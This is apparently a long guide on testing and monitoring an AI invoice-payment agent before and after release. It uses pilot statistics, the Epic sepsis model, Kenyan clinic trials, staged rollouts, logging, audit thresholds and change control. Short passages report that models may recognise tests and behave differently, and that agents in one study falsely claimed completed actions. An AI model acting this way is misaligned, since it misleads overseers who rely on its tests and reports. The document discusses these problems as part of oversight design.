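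That is too pessimistic for this company, which has other evidence about its agent, such as tests showing that the payment system refuses accounts outside the supplier file. But Littlewood and Strigini show that someone who tests a system for only a thousand hours can't be confident it will run for a million without failure unless they more or less believed that before the test. Similarly, most of the director's confidence about rare errors would come from the permission tests and the design of the controls, so those deserve more scrutiny than the pilot's clean record.

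Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND applied similar arithmetic to driverless cars. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, a trade article about their work, cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they kill no more than 1.09 people per 100 million miles. The rule of three gives this figure. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than twelve years to drive that far. Kalra and Paddock conclude in *Driving to Safety* that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before release.

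Assessing more common harms takes less driving. Human drivers had a rate of 78 injuries per 100 million miles in 2015, according to RAND testimony that makes the same argument. By the rule of three, about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show a lower rate.

A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* asks why anyone would test with only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove an hour a day, they would cover even the 8.8 billion miles in a longer calculation in 14 years instead of 400. The arithmetic is right, but a fleet that size on public roads is no longer a pilot, and the public would take the risk before the evidence arrived.

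### Easy cases, close attention and absent fraudsters

Even a very large pilot can mislead if later cases differ from the ones in it. Suppose half of the company's invoices come from long-standing suppliers, and the agent gets 0.5% of those and 2.5% of the others wrong. Its overall ordinary error rate is then 1.5%, as in the company's earlier test. A pilot with only long-standing suppliers would show about five errors in 1,000 invoices. The company would then expect 50 errors a month in full use, when the real number would be 150.

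Companies reasonably choose friendly users and simple cases for a pilot to limit the damage if something fails. They should write down what they left out, and exclude those cases from the next release until they have tested them separately.

Staff also pay unusual attention during a pilot. At Penda, clinicians first used the assistant for a month with training but no follow-up, and treatment errors fell by 4.3%, which could have been chance. Penda then added coaching and staff champions, and showed clinicians how their individual scores compared with their colleagues'. Over the next seven weeks, treatment errors were 12.7% lower with the assistant than without it. The coaching may not explain all of the larger reduction, because Penda had also improved the tool. Still, a company that coaches its pilot users intensively and then sends everyone else an instruction video should not expect the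 same results.

Fraudsters are probably absent from a small pilot. Few would happen to forge an invoice from one of the twenty chosen suppliers in those two months, and none would yet know that an agent reads the invoices. So a clean record in the pilot is little evidence of how well the agent will handle people who try to deceive it.

A two-month pilot also can't cover everything that happens in a year. It might miss the rush before the accounts close, the summer when half the clerks are away, or the week a large supplier changes its name and bank.

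### Models that recognise a test

AI models may behave differently when they recognise a test, a difficulty that Butler and Finelli did not have to consider. System cards, the reports that developers publish about new models, now describe models that show signs of recognising tests, sometimes by remarking in their written reasoning that a scenario looks artificial. If a model behaved more carefully in a test than at work, the test would make it look safer than it is. A model could also be less careful in a test, for example with payments that it treats as simulated.

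This problem affects a pilot on real invoices less than a laboratory test. But the company's evidence about forgeries comes from planted invoices, and an agent might notice that they are odd. To make this less likely, the company can make them from genuine invoices, send them through the usual inbox, and keep words such as "test" out of file names and instructions. It can also compare how many checks the agent makes on planted invoices and on ordinary ones of similar difficulty. If the agent checks the planted ones more thoroughly, the company should distrust the result. Similar treatment is reassuring but not proof, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

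### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals have already found that good results in one setting can hold up badly in another. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and prompt treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells medical record software, released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC, which measures how well the model ranks patients who develop sepsis above those who do not, of 0.76 to 0.83.

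Researchers at the University of Michigan then tested the model on 38,455 stays in their own hospital. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reports an AUC of 0.63, where guessing would give 0.5. At the alert threshold they studied, the model flagged 18% of patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis. Only 7% of the sepsis patients were both flagged by the model and not treated promptly by clinicians, so the alerts rarely gave staff useful new information.

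The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains much of the gap. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used clinical criteria closer to the official ones and removed scores from after the clinician had acted. One of the researchers, Karandeep Singh, said that Epic's analysis used a different definition and was not wrong.

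The comparison therefore changed both the hospital and the definition of success. An invoice pilot could have the same problem if it credited the agent with invoices that a clerk had quietly corrected.

Later studies show that the model's performance also depends on the setting. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) applied one definition of sepsis in four US health systems and found that the original model's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that the model caught only 14.7% of cases in two county emergency departments, with a median warning time of zero minutes.

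Results can also change over time within one hospital. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that the University of Michigan paused the sepsis model's alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first Covid patient, because nurses said there were too many. A pilot in 2019 could not have included Covid patients.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own records. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits and found an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92. The new version beat the original at all four sites. But the score that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more patients than it expected. Between 13% and 26% of patients flagged at these thresholds had sepsis.

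The new results also leave some patients out. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if no blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who already met the sepsis criteria by then. These patients made up 9.8% to 30.1% of all sepsis cases at the four sites. The AUC also depends on what is counted. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports an AUC of 0.86 for the second version when each hospital stay is counted once, but 0.62 when every prediction is counted, which is closer to what a nurse who has to answer each alert experiences.

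Wong and colleagues recommend that every hospital test the model locally. According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version in August 2025, and more than 100 organisations were still using the original.

### Two trials in Kenyan clinics

Penda's study of AI Consult is a much better model for a pilot. Penda's quality team first audited 100 random cases from an earlier version of the tool and found no unsafe advice. The study then randomly assigned about half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics to use the new version from January to April 2025, while the rest worked without it. It covers 39,849 visits to 106 clinicians.

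Independent physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the assistant. In the main period, clinicians with it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or about one fewer treatment error for every 14 visits. Staff safety reports included no case of harm caused by the assistant's advice.

The study has weaknesses. OpenAI, whose GPT-4o model the assistant used, funded the study and took part in the analysis. The physicians often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. They also judged written notes, and the assistant encouraged clinicians to write fuller ones, so part of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) used stronger measures to evaluate a similar tool at two Nigerian clinics. Physicians on site examined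 and treated the same patients before judging the care plans, and laboratory tests checked for common conditions.

Patients' own reports were less clear. At Penda, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had the assistant said they were not feeling better after about a week, compared with 4.3% of other patients. This difference could be due to chance.

A second trial in the same network measured patient outcomes. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports on 9,691 patients enrolled between April and July 2025 and followed for 14 days. Treatment failure, such as returning with the same symptoms or needing emergency care, occurred in 2.2% of patients with the assistant and 2.0% of those without it. These raw percentages are hard to compare because one busy clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the assistant group and 9% of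 those in the other group. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the assistant, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

Clinicians who had the assistant again wrote better notes, and experts more often approved of their diagnoses and treatment plans. A benefit to patients remains unproven, though the trial could not rule out a modest one. Nobody had pushed clinicians to use the assistant this time, and they fully followed its advice in only 19.5% of 1,000 consultations with a red alert, the most serious kind.

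The trial also shows that even a careful study can establish little about rare harm. The reviewers attributed no serious event to the assistant. But with 4,693 patients in that group, by the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 0.064%, or about 250 serious events a year at Penda's 400,000 annual visits. The researchers had planned for a design effect of 1.5 because each clinician saw about 90 patients, and applying it raises the figure to nearly 400. Agweyu and colleagues say that the trial was too small to detect rare harms. Detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions would have taken more than 100,000 patients.

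### How to get more from a pilot

The invoice company can run the agent in shadow mode on all 10,000 invoices a month while letting it pay only the 500 in the pilot. Within three months the company would have 30,000 decisions on invoices from every kind of supplier, and the shadow decisions could not lose money. Where the agent and the clerks chose different bank accounts, somebody would check who was right. The company would still need the pilot to learn how clerks behave.

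Shadow mode also allows comparisons. Penda ran the assistant silently for the clinicians who did not have it and logged the warnings they would have received. In the first month, clinicians who saw the warnings left serious problems unresolved almost as often as those who did not, which showed Penda that they were ignoring good advice. By the end, about 20% of visits with the assistant still had an unresolved red alert, compared with 40% without it.

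A comparison group protects the company from crediting or blaming the agent for changes it didn't cause. If a new purchasing system arrives during the pilot and errors fall by a third, the agent may not have caused the drop. The company could randomly assign 200 suppliers to the agent and 200 to the clerks for the same months. It should also check that the groups stay separate. In the second Kenyan trial, a configuration error briefly gave the assistant to some clinicians who weren't supposed to have it, which affected 45 consultations.

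Deliberately collecting cases of rare situations is much more efficient than waiting for them. Suppose 20 invoices a month come from suppliers with two bank accounts on file, where the agent might easily pick the wrong one. A pilot of 1,000 random invoices would include about two of them, while fifteen months of old records would supply 300. If the agent handles all 300 correctly, its error rate on such invoices is probably below 1%, which means fewer than one misdirected payment every five months. The same calculation would not work for forgeries, because forgers change their methods.

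The company should also decide before the pilot what will stop it. One misdirected payment should be enough, as in the release record. For ordinary errors, the company could set a monthly limit. If it picks the pilot's 500 monthly invoices at random and clerks carefully recheck them all, an error rate of 1.5% would produce an average of seven or eight errors a month. Pausing the pilot at 15 errors would cause a false alarm in about one month in a hundred and would catch a rise to 4% about nine times in ten.

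Someone outside the project should have the power to apply these rules. In the second Kenyan trial, an independent board reviewed safety after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend changing, suspending or ending the trial. The pilot should also have a fixed end date, because a team that keeps extending a pilot until the results look good will eventually get a good month by luck.

### Growing in steps

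A staged rollout can collect evidence about rare errors much faster than a long pilot, while it limits how much the company can lose at each step. The invoice company might plan three stages, all with a limit of 2,000 euros per payment:

| Stage | Invoices a month | Months | Clean invoices so far | Highest plausible rate of serious errors | Serious errors this would allow next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
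| Twenty suppliers | 500 | 2 | 1,000 | 0.3% | 18 in the second stage |
| Several hundred suppliers | 2,000 | 3 | 7,000 | 0.043% | 10 in the third stage |
| All invoices under the limit | 6,000 | 4 | 31,000 | Just under 0.01% | 1 a month at 10,000 invoices |

If no serious error occurs, the company reaches an upper bound of one in 10,000 in nine months instead of five years. The last column can help it decide how fast to increase the volume. After any number of invoices without a serious error, the rule of three still allows for up to about three in the next batch of the same size, or 18 if the next batch is six times as large. At 2,000 euros each, 18 errors would cost 36,000 euros. If the company could not accept that loss, it should choose a smaller increase.

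The table is optimistic because it treats all the invoices as independent and equally difficult. The first thousand came from easy suppliers and may be weak evidence about the rest. A cautious company would count only the 24,000 from the third stage, which gives a limit of 0.0125%. A change to the agent partway through would also weaken the earlier evidence.

None of the stages includes an invoice above 2,000 euros. Larger invoices may come from different suppliers, follow different approval rules and attract more determined fraud. The company needs evidence about those invoices before it raises the limit, even if the pilot found no problems with smaller ones.

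### The cost of waiting

Delaying release can also do harm. During the first Penda study, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after seeing a clinician who did not have the assistant. The assistant was running in shadow mode and had raised several red alerts about the patient's heart and lungs, which the clinician could not see. Korom and colleagues judge that the alerts might have prevented the lapse in care if the clinician had seen and followed them. But an infant in the assistant group also died, early in the rollout, when red alerts did not reliably appear on the screen, so faster release would have helped only if the tool worked properly.

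Delaying release is hardest to justify where current practice is dangerous. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of surgery, where people make enough mistakes that even a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk. Release is also easier to defend when the system only gives advice, as AI Consult does, and a clinician makes the decision.

But the claim that delay leads to deaths also needs evidence. The first Kenyan study suggested large benefits, but the second did not show that fewer patients suffered a treatment failure. Hospitals that moved quickly in the Epic case got a model that missed most sepsis cases at Michigan and flagged about eight patients for nurses to evaluate for every real case it found.

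Each month the invoice company waits, it forgoes the agent's savings of about 34,000 euros, or 3.40 euros an invoice, before the agent's own costs. The company can roughly calculate how much evidence is worth waiting for. If s is the saving per invoice and L is the loss from a serious error, the agent pays for itself as long as it adds fewer than s/L serious errors per invoice to those the clerks would have made. By the rule of three, the company needs about 3L/s invoices without a serious error to show that.

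If a misdirected payment costs 20,000 euros, this comes to about 17,600 invoices. A payment limit of 2,000 euros reduces it to about 1,800, so the company can start saving money after about a tenth as many invoices. Like the earlier cost calculation, the formula suits only losses that the company itself bears.

The company can also use the agent widely before trusting it to make payments. Under the "propose" grant, clerks would spend about 500 hours a month approving all 10,000 payments, instead of 1,000 hours matching by hand. As long as the software records the agent's original proposals, before clerks correct them, three months would supply the 30,000 cases that the pilot would have taken five years to collect.

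## What should be monitored after release?

By the end of a staged rollout, the invoice company has good evidence about its agent, but all of it concerns past invoices. The company may also recheck fewer payments as people get used to the agent, so it could be collecting the least evidence when the agent has the most power. It needs a way to tell when the release decision no longer holds.

No settled method exists for this. In 2025, NIST held three workshops on monitoring AI systems after release, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Its staff also reviewed 87 papers. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, sort the results into six kinds of monitoring, to which the last column adds examples for the invoice agent:

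| Kind | NIST's question | What the invoice company could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Errors in a random sample of invoices |
| Operations | Is the service consistent? | Response times, failed bank checks, unprocessed invoices |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to people, and of high quality? | Planted errors that clerks catch, time spent on each review |
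| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Forged invoices received, attempts at forbidden actions |
| Compliance | Does it follow the rules that apply? | Missing logs, expired approvals |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Whether small suppliers now wait longer for their money |

Workshop participants said they lacked trusted guidelines for methods and tools. They also said information was poorly shared, since companies have little incentive to report incidents and deployers often cannot see inside the models they buy. Competition pushes companies to launch quickly, and customers may not pay extra for monitoring. Human factors made up a larger share of workshop comments than of the papers, which could mean researchers have neglected them.

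NIST's announcement of the findings, *New Report*, calls AI monitoring "a vast and fragmented space". The report lists difficulties but does not tell a company what to do. Its quotations come from notes of anonymous discussions and its literature search ended in June 2025, so it cannot show how common each problem is today. It also leaves some basic questions open, such as how often to monitor and "If anything is found, who can act on it?" A company can answer both questions for a single workflow, even if there is no general answer.

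### What to log

The company should be able to reconstruct any payment months later. For each invoice, it could record:

- the invoice, the order, the amount and the bank account that received the money
- the versions of the agent, its instructions and its tools
- every tool the agent called, with the result or error
- the agent's confidence score, and what a clerk changed
- anything that happened later, such as a complaint or a refund.

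OpenTelemetry, a project that publishes common formats for software logs, has a draft format for AI agents. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* includes the agent's version, any error, the model the software requested, and the model that answered. Comparing the two models could reveal that the provider switched models without notice. The company would probably have to add the clerks' corrections and later outcomes itself.

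Payment records should come from the payment system, because agents sometimes report work they have not done. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied 1,730 failed runs from a benchmark of simulated customer service. In 36% of them, the agent told the customer that it had completed an action, such as a refund, when it had not. The share ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, whose written reasoning tended to contain arguments that the action must have worked rather than checks that it had.

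### Why service measures miss wrong answers

Most software monitoring measures speed, cost and whether the service is running, so it can miss errors such as an agent paying the wrong account.

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes 22 failures in a personal-assistant agent over eight weeks. The system had 4,286 automated tests and 827 further checks, and nearly all of them passed while it was failing. In one case, a malformed character caused a request to fail, and the software saved the error messages as notes. A language model then looked for themes in the error messages, wrote an analysis of a nonexistent crisis at the AI company Hugging Face, and sent it to the user as a routine digest.

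The failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days, and a person reading the output found about 70% of them. The study covered one system, and its only owner, Wu, wrote the paper with an AI model's help. It included only failures that the automated checks had missed, so it can't show how often such checks work. But it is a good reason to have someone read the agent's finished work regularly, as Wu now does for 30 minutes a week.

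Even a measure of quality can miss a failure if it measures the wrong quality. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) cites a study of seven failure modes in working agents, in which no standard measure detected more than two. In one case, accuracy stayed between 86% and 88% while the variety of the outputs fell by a factor of 6.5. Omissions are also easy to overlook because the output can look normal. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that they made up most of the failures in its collection. The invoice company can catch many omissions by checking that the number of invoices that arrive matches the number that the agent pays or passes to a clerk.

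Monitors fail too. In Wu's system, 67 of the checks had contained no working code for months and had passed every time. During the 60-day failure, the diagnostic tools didn't have permission to read the files they were supposed to examine, so they returned nothing, and the software recorded this as normal. A report of "no mismatches" should therefore include the number of invoices compared. The company should also occasionally create a mismatch in a test account to see whether the alarm goes off.

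Using an AI model as the monitor does not remove this problem. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026), a follow-up study, describes an automated observer whose AI judge had to quote its evidence word for word. During development, the observer had ten silent failures of its own, including two in which it confidently reported that a working safeguard was faulty.

### Late outcomes and biased signals

It can take weeks or months to discover misdirected payments and bad loans, and a bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Meanwhile, the company has to rely on other signals, each of which can be misleading.

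Complaints come only from people who notice an error and have a reason to mention it. An underpaid supplier will probably complain, but an overpaid one may not. Complaints can also be hard to interpret. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains how three changes made its coding agent worse in March and April 2026. Users began complaining soon after the first change was made on 4 March, but Anthropic initially found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation, and neither its tests nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems. Anthropic fixed the last problem on 20 April and says it found the causes through users' reports, especially specific, reproducible examples.

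Deployers can use their own logs to spot changes in an agent's behavior. InfoQ (2026) describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 session files from the same agent, which found that the agent had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first. The post confirmed only some of her claims, but the symptoms matched closely. The invoice company could track how many records its agent opens before it pays. It could then see a sudden drop the same day, though a drop would not prove that errors had risen.

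The number of reversals, or decisions later overturned, depends on who appeals. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* covers requests to US health insurers to approve treatment in advance, whether or not AI was involved. Only 11.5% of refusals led to an appeal, but 80.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part, so about 9% of all refusals ended in a known reversal. If the refusals nobody appealed were wrong just as often as the appealed ones, about 81% of all refusals were wrong. It isn't clear from the data which figure is closer to the true error rate. In newer data from KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain*, 67% of appeals succeeded. Clerks' corrections are also hard to interpret, because a drop could mean that the agent has improved or that the clerks have stopped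 checking its work.

AI graders can examine every case, but they tend to accept an agent's confident claims. Advani asked five models from 2024 and 2025 to pick out the runs in which the agent falsely reported success. The best set-up had an AUC of 0.64, while a simple detector based on word patterns reached about 0.83. Newer graders may do better.

Advani also reports that the detector found 72% of the false reports by flagging a tenth of the runs, and that the best grader found 13%. This comparison is unfair to the grader because nearly half the runs in its test were false reports, so even a perfect grader could have found only about a fifth of them by flagging a tenth of the runs. Half of the detector's flags were false alarms. The invoice company can avoid much of this guesswork by comparing the agent's report with the bank's record of the payment.

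Random audits are the best of these signals for ordinary errors because every invoice has the same chance of selection, but they are unlikely to catch rare, serious ones. If the agent misdirects three payments a month, a random sample of 200 has only about a 6% chance of including one. The company should therefore also reconcile suppliers' statements with its payments each month.

### Drift in inputs and drift in errors

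Drift can affect the invoices, the agent's error rate, or both. If many suppliers switch from scanned invoices to digital ones, the inputs change a great deal, but the agent may make fewer errors. The agent can also start getting many invoices wrong even though they look the same as before, for example if the company changes its rule on early-payment discounts and nobody updates the agent's instructions.

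*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) recommends separate statistical tests for changes in inputs and changes in performance. The input test compares recent cases with those from before release. The performance test checks whether errors have risen by more than an amount fixed in advance. Only the performance test requires the correct answers.

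Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026), in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, show that input tests can fail badly at detecting a decline in a model's performance. Their model used survey data to predict which technology workers seek mental health treatment. It relied heavily on how much a condition interfered with the person's work. In a simulation, the researchers gradually weakened the link between interference and treatment without changing the inputs. The share of the model's positive predictions that were right fell from 78% to below 70%. None of three kinds of input monitor gave a reliable alarm, and the alerts that did appear were unrelated to the size of the drift.

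The researchers built the simulation so that input monitors had nothing to find, so it doesn't show how often this happens in practice. It also shows how late outcomes delay alarms. An alarm based on actual errors went off after about ten days when outcomes were known immediately, and about a week later when they were delayed by a week. With a month's delay, it never went off, which is unsurprising because the simulation lasted only about five weeks. Still, a real company would have used the worse model throughout those weeks.

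Some methods try to detect falling performance without knowing the outcomes. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) describes one that looks for disagreement between predictions and aims to ignore harmless shifts. Its guarantees depend on assumptions about the shift, and its detection rate varied between runs. The invoice company therefore has good reason to check more invoices when the inputs change, but stable readings from an input monitor don't justify checking fewer.

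### Two hundred invoices a month

The company that set its limit at 5% released the original agent, which makes ordinary errors on 3% of invoices before review. Each month, an experienced clerk checks the agent's original matches on 200 random invoices. The clerk should find about six errors, and the company investigates if the clerk finds 11 or more.

If the error rate is still 3%, the clerk will find 11 or more errors by chance in about 4% of months, which means about one false alarm every two years. If the rate doubles to 6%, the clerk should find about 12 errors a month on average, but has only about a 66% chance of finding at least 11 in a given month. There is therefore about a 34% chance that more than 10,000 invoices pass before anyone notices the change, and about a 12% chance that more than 20,000 do. The company can notice somewhat sooner by spreading the checks over the month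 and raising the alarm at the 11th error, without waiting for the monthly total.

These figures assume that the clerk finds every error. A clerk who caught only 60% of them would have about an 11% chance of raising the alarm after the error rate doubled. The audit therefore needs to be slower than ordinary review, perhaps ten minutes per invoice.

A larger sample helps:

| Invoices checked a month | Hours | Alarm at | False alarms | Chance of noticing a rise to 4.5% | Chance of noticing a rise to 6% |
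|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 33 | 11 errors | 4% of months | 29% | 66% |
| 400 | 67 | 19 errors | 4% of months | 44% | 88% |
| 1,000 | 167 | 41 errors | 3% of months | 75% | Over 99% |

For errors that cost little, the largest sample is probably not worth its cost. If clerks see 70% of the errors and fix 60% of those, a doubling of errors adds about 174 uncorrected errors a month, costing about 7,000 euros at 40 euros each. Checking 1,000 invoices instead of 200 would reveal the doubling about half a month earlier on average, saving roughly 3,500 euros each time it happened, but the extra checks would cost about 5,300 euros every month. The calculation would be very different for refused loans, where other people bear the loss.

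Targeted samples can detect some problems much more efficiently. Suppose 400 invoices a month come from suppliers that have just changed their layout, and the agent now gets 30% of them wrong. The overall error rate rises only to about 4.1%, and the random audit has about a one in five chance of raising the alarm. But if the clerk also checks 50 invoices from those suppliers, which takes about eight hours, 15 of them should be wrong instead of the usual one or two. The company can target suppliers with new layouts, new bank details or unusually large invoices, but it should keep the random sample as well, since targeted checks miss problems in invoices nobody thought to target. It should not combine the results of the two samples into a single error rate.

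The improved agent needs a different threshold. Under its release record, clerks stop the agent if they find five errors in a month's 200 random checks of unflagged invoices. They usually find one or two. If the error rate among those invoices doubled, they would find five or more in only about 12% of months. The company should start investigating at three errors. It would then have a false alarm about one month in seven, and in any given month it would notice a doubled error rate nearly half the time.

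### Triggers and the people who act on them

An alarm is useful only if somebody has the authority to respond. For the company with the original agent, the rules might be:

| Trigger | Response | Who may act |
|---|---|---|
| 11 errors in the random sample, or five in a targeted sample of 50 | Closer review: check 400 more invoices within a week | Head of accounts |
| The closer review puts the error rate above 5% | Reduced powers: clerks approve every payment | Head of accounts |
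| The errors began when the agent or its instructions changed | Rollback to the earlier version | Engineer on duty |
| A payment to the wrong party, a successful forbidden action, or missing logs | Shutdown: no more payments | Any clerk |
| Checking and correcting the agent costs more than it saves, or no supported version passes the tests | Retirement | Finance director |

Stopping the agent should be easier than restarting it. A clerk should be able to stop it without permission, because waiting may let a fraudster empty an account, while an unnecessary stop delays some payments by a day. Restarting should require the finance director's approval and evidence that somebody has found and fixed the cause.

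Rollback helps only if a change to the system caused the fault. If the supplier file is wrong or forgers have found a new method, the earlier version will probably make the same mistakes. Reducing the system's powers can backfire if the clerks are already behind, because they will have more payments to approve and less time for each. In that case, it is safer to hold some payments.

Some triggers should work automatically, since no clerk can react within seconds. For example, the software might block further payments if several go to one new account within an hour. The alarm must not depend on the system it monitors. Wu describes a nine-hour outage during which three separate alarms failed. A feature that silenced messages at night also silenced emergency alerts, a monitor recorded a warning but sent it to nobody, and a restart script reported success without checking. The invoice company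 could send its alarms through a telephone service that shares nothing with the agent's server.

### Enough clerks to take over

People will be reluctant to shut the agent down if invoices would then go unpaid. Matching all 10,000 of a month's invoices by hand would take nearly seven full-time clerks. If the company has kept only three, they can match about 4,500 a month and would be about 1,300 invoices behind after a week without the agent.

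The company can limit this in several ways. If the agent's matches are still mostly right, the three clerks could approve about 9,000 a month, which is nearly enough to keep up. They could handle the invoices closest to their due dates first, and the company could arrange in advance to borrow trained staff from another department. It should test the plan by running without the agent for a day or two each year. The test would also show whether the clerks can still use the old screens and whether the company still has the software licence for them.

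### Learning from incidents

The company should investigate near misses as well as losses. If a clerk cancels a misdirected payment during the end-of-day hold, the company loses no money, but the error exposes the same weakness as a payment that gets through.

Before anybody repairs the fault, Wu requires a written analysis that reconstructs the sequence of events, explains why the failure happened now and not earlier, and separates three kinds of cause. Suppose the agent pays a fraudster after the fraudster calls a clerk and persuades them to change a supplier's bank details. The trigger is the call. The amplifier, which spreads the damage, is a supplier file that the agent trusts for every later invoice. The concealer is that nobody reads the payment list on Fridays. The company cannot stop fraudsters from calling, but it can fix the other two. Wu also recommends recording how long the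 failure went unnoticed and who finally noticed it, which shows where monitoring is weakest.

The engineers should then turn each incident into a test by adding the invoice to the test set along with close variants, such as another supplier, a different currency or a smaller change to the account number. They should keep these cases apart from the random sample, or adding them will raise the measured error rate even if the system performs no worse. In Wu's system, existing checks fully covered none of 15 incidents, but checks added afterwards would at least partly block a repeat of 13. After one mistake was fixed only in the program where it occurred, the same mistake appeared in eight others two days later.

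It is less clear where to report faults outside the company. A NIST workshop participant asked, "Where do I report model behavior vs traditional security vulnerabilities?" Rao and colleagues found no standard answer, and the public databases of AI incidents each use their own criteria. If the system misdirects a payment, the company should call its bank at once, since speed affects the chance of recovering the money. It should also send the provider an example that reproduces the fault, and meet any legal duty to notify the authorities. Spending an hour listing these contacts beforehand could save the company a day during an incident.

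### Cost, privacy and the clerks

Checking 200 random and 50 targeted invoices takes about 42 hours a month and costs roughly 1,700 euros, about 5% of the 34,000 euros the agent saves. Having a second AI model judge every step can be much more expensive. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) reports that it costs more than running the agent itself.

The same paper reports a test of a cheaper check, in which ordinary software recalculates the agent's total from the data it received and confirms that it took every required step. The check caught 96% of failures in one set of runs and 93% in another, and it raised no false alarms in 127 failure-free runs. By the rule of three, the false alarm rate could still be as high as 2.4%, or about 240 invoices a month. The check cannot detect a plausible but wrong value in the data, such as a fraudulent account number in the supplier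 file.

Detailed logs can contain names, bank details and confidential prices, which would give a thief much of what is needed to forge an invoice. OpenTelemetry's draft omits instructions and messages unless the company opts in, but without them an investigator may not be able to tell why the agent made a mistake. A reasonable compromise is to log basic facts for every invoice and keep the full text of instructions and messages only for audited cases and incidents, with restricted access and a set deletion date. The log needs only the invoice's number because the invoice itself is already in the accounting system.

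Detailed logs, like planted errors, monitor the clerks as well as the AI system. *Adoption Telemetry* (Young, 2026), a proposal for measuring how staff take up AI tools, argues for reporting on groups and never on individuals, because scoring each person would damage the trust that honest data depends on. This advice is harder to follow in a department of three clerks, where everyone can guess whose numbers fell. The company also has to record who approved each payment, because an investigator may need to ask that person what the screen showed. It can keep names in the log for that purpose, leave them out of routine reports, and agree with the clerks in advance on who may look them up and why.

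## When does a change call for a new release decision?

Live monitoring can catch a decline only after it has begun, but when the company plans a change, or hears of one from its provider, it can test first. The release record covers version 2.3 of the invoice agent, with an exact model, instructions, tools and permissions. Even correcting a spelling mistake in the instructions produces a version that the finance director never approved. But if every correction needed a full test and a signature, engineers would probably start making corrections without telling anybody. The company needs to agree beforehand how much testing and what approval each kind of change requires.

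### How much to test

A quick regression test reruns a fixed set of old cases to check that the agent still handles them correctly. A full test repeats the acceptance test on fresh invoices. It also repeats the tests with forged invoices, the permission tests and, if the change affects the clerks, the test with planted errors. A new release decision adds independent review and a signature.

| Change | What it could affect | Minimum response |
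|---|---|---|
| New wording in the mismatch report | How clerks read the report | Quick regression test |
| Routine update of the supplier file | Matches for the suppliers concerned | Quick regression test, and a check of any new bank details |
| New matching instruction or reasoning setting | Any match | Full test |
| Provider updates or withdraws the model | Any match, and the confidence scores | Full test, and a new threshold for review |
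| New tool, such as one that emails suppliers | Actions that nobody has tested | New decision |
| Higher payment limit | The cost of each error | New decision |
| New users or invoices, such as a foreign subsidiary's | Whether the test sample still represents the work | New decision |
| 50% more invoices for the same clerks | The time clerks have for each invoice | Test of the clerks, and a new decision if they miss the target |

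An agent needs a new release decision before its payment limit rises from 2,000 to 20,000 euros, even if it passes every test, because the director accepted the risk of losing only 2,000 euros at a time.

Growth in volume is easy to overlook because the software hasn't changed. If the company receives 15,000 invoices a month instead of 10,000, its clerks have two minutes for each flagged invoice instead of three. By the search formula used earlier, they would catch about 46% of the errors they see, down from 60%.

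### Two more right, ten newly wrong

Suppose the engineers move the agent to a newer model and run both versions on the same 400 invoices. The old version gets 388 right and the new one 390, which looks like a slight improvement. Comparing the results invoice by invoice gives a different picture:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 378 | 10 |
| Old version wrong | 12 | 0 |

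The new version fixed all 12 old errors but made 10 new ones. If the old errors were missed discounts that cost 40 euros each, and the new ones are on large payments and cost 500 euros each, the fixes save 480 euros and the new errors cost 5,000 euros. At the same error rates over 10,000 invoices a month, the new version would make fewer errors than the old one, but it would save 12,000 euros and lose 125,000.

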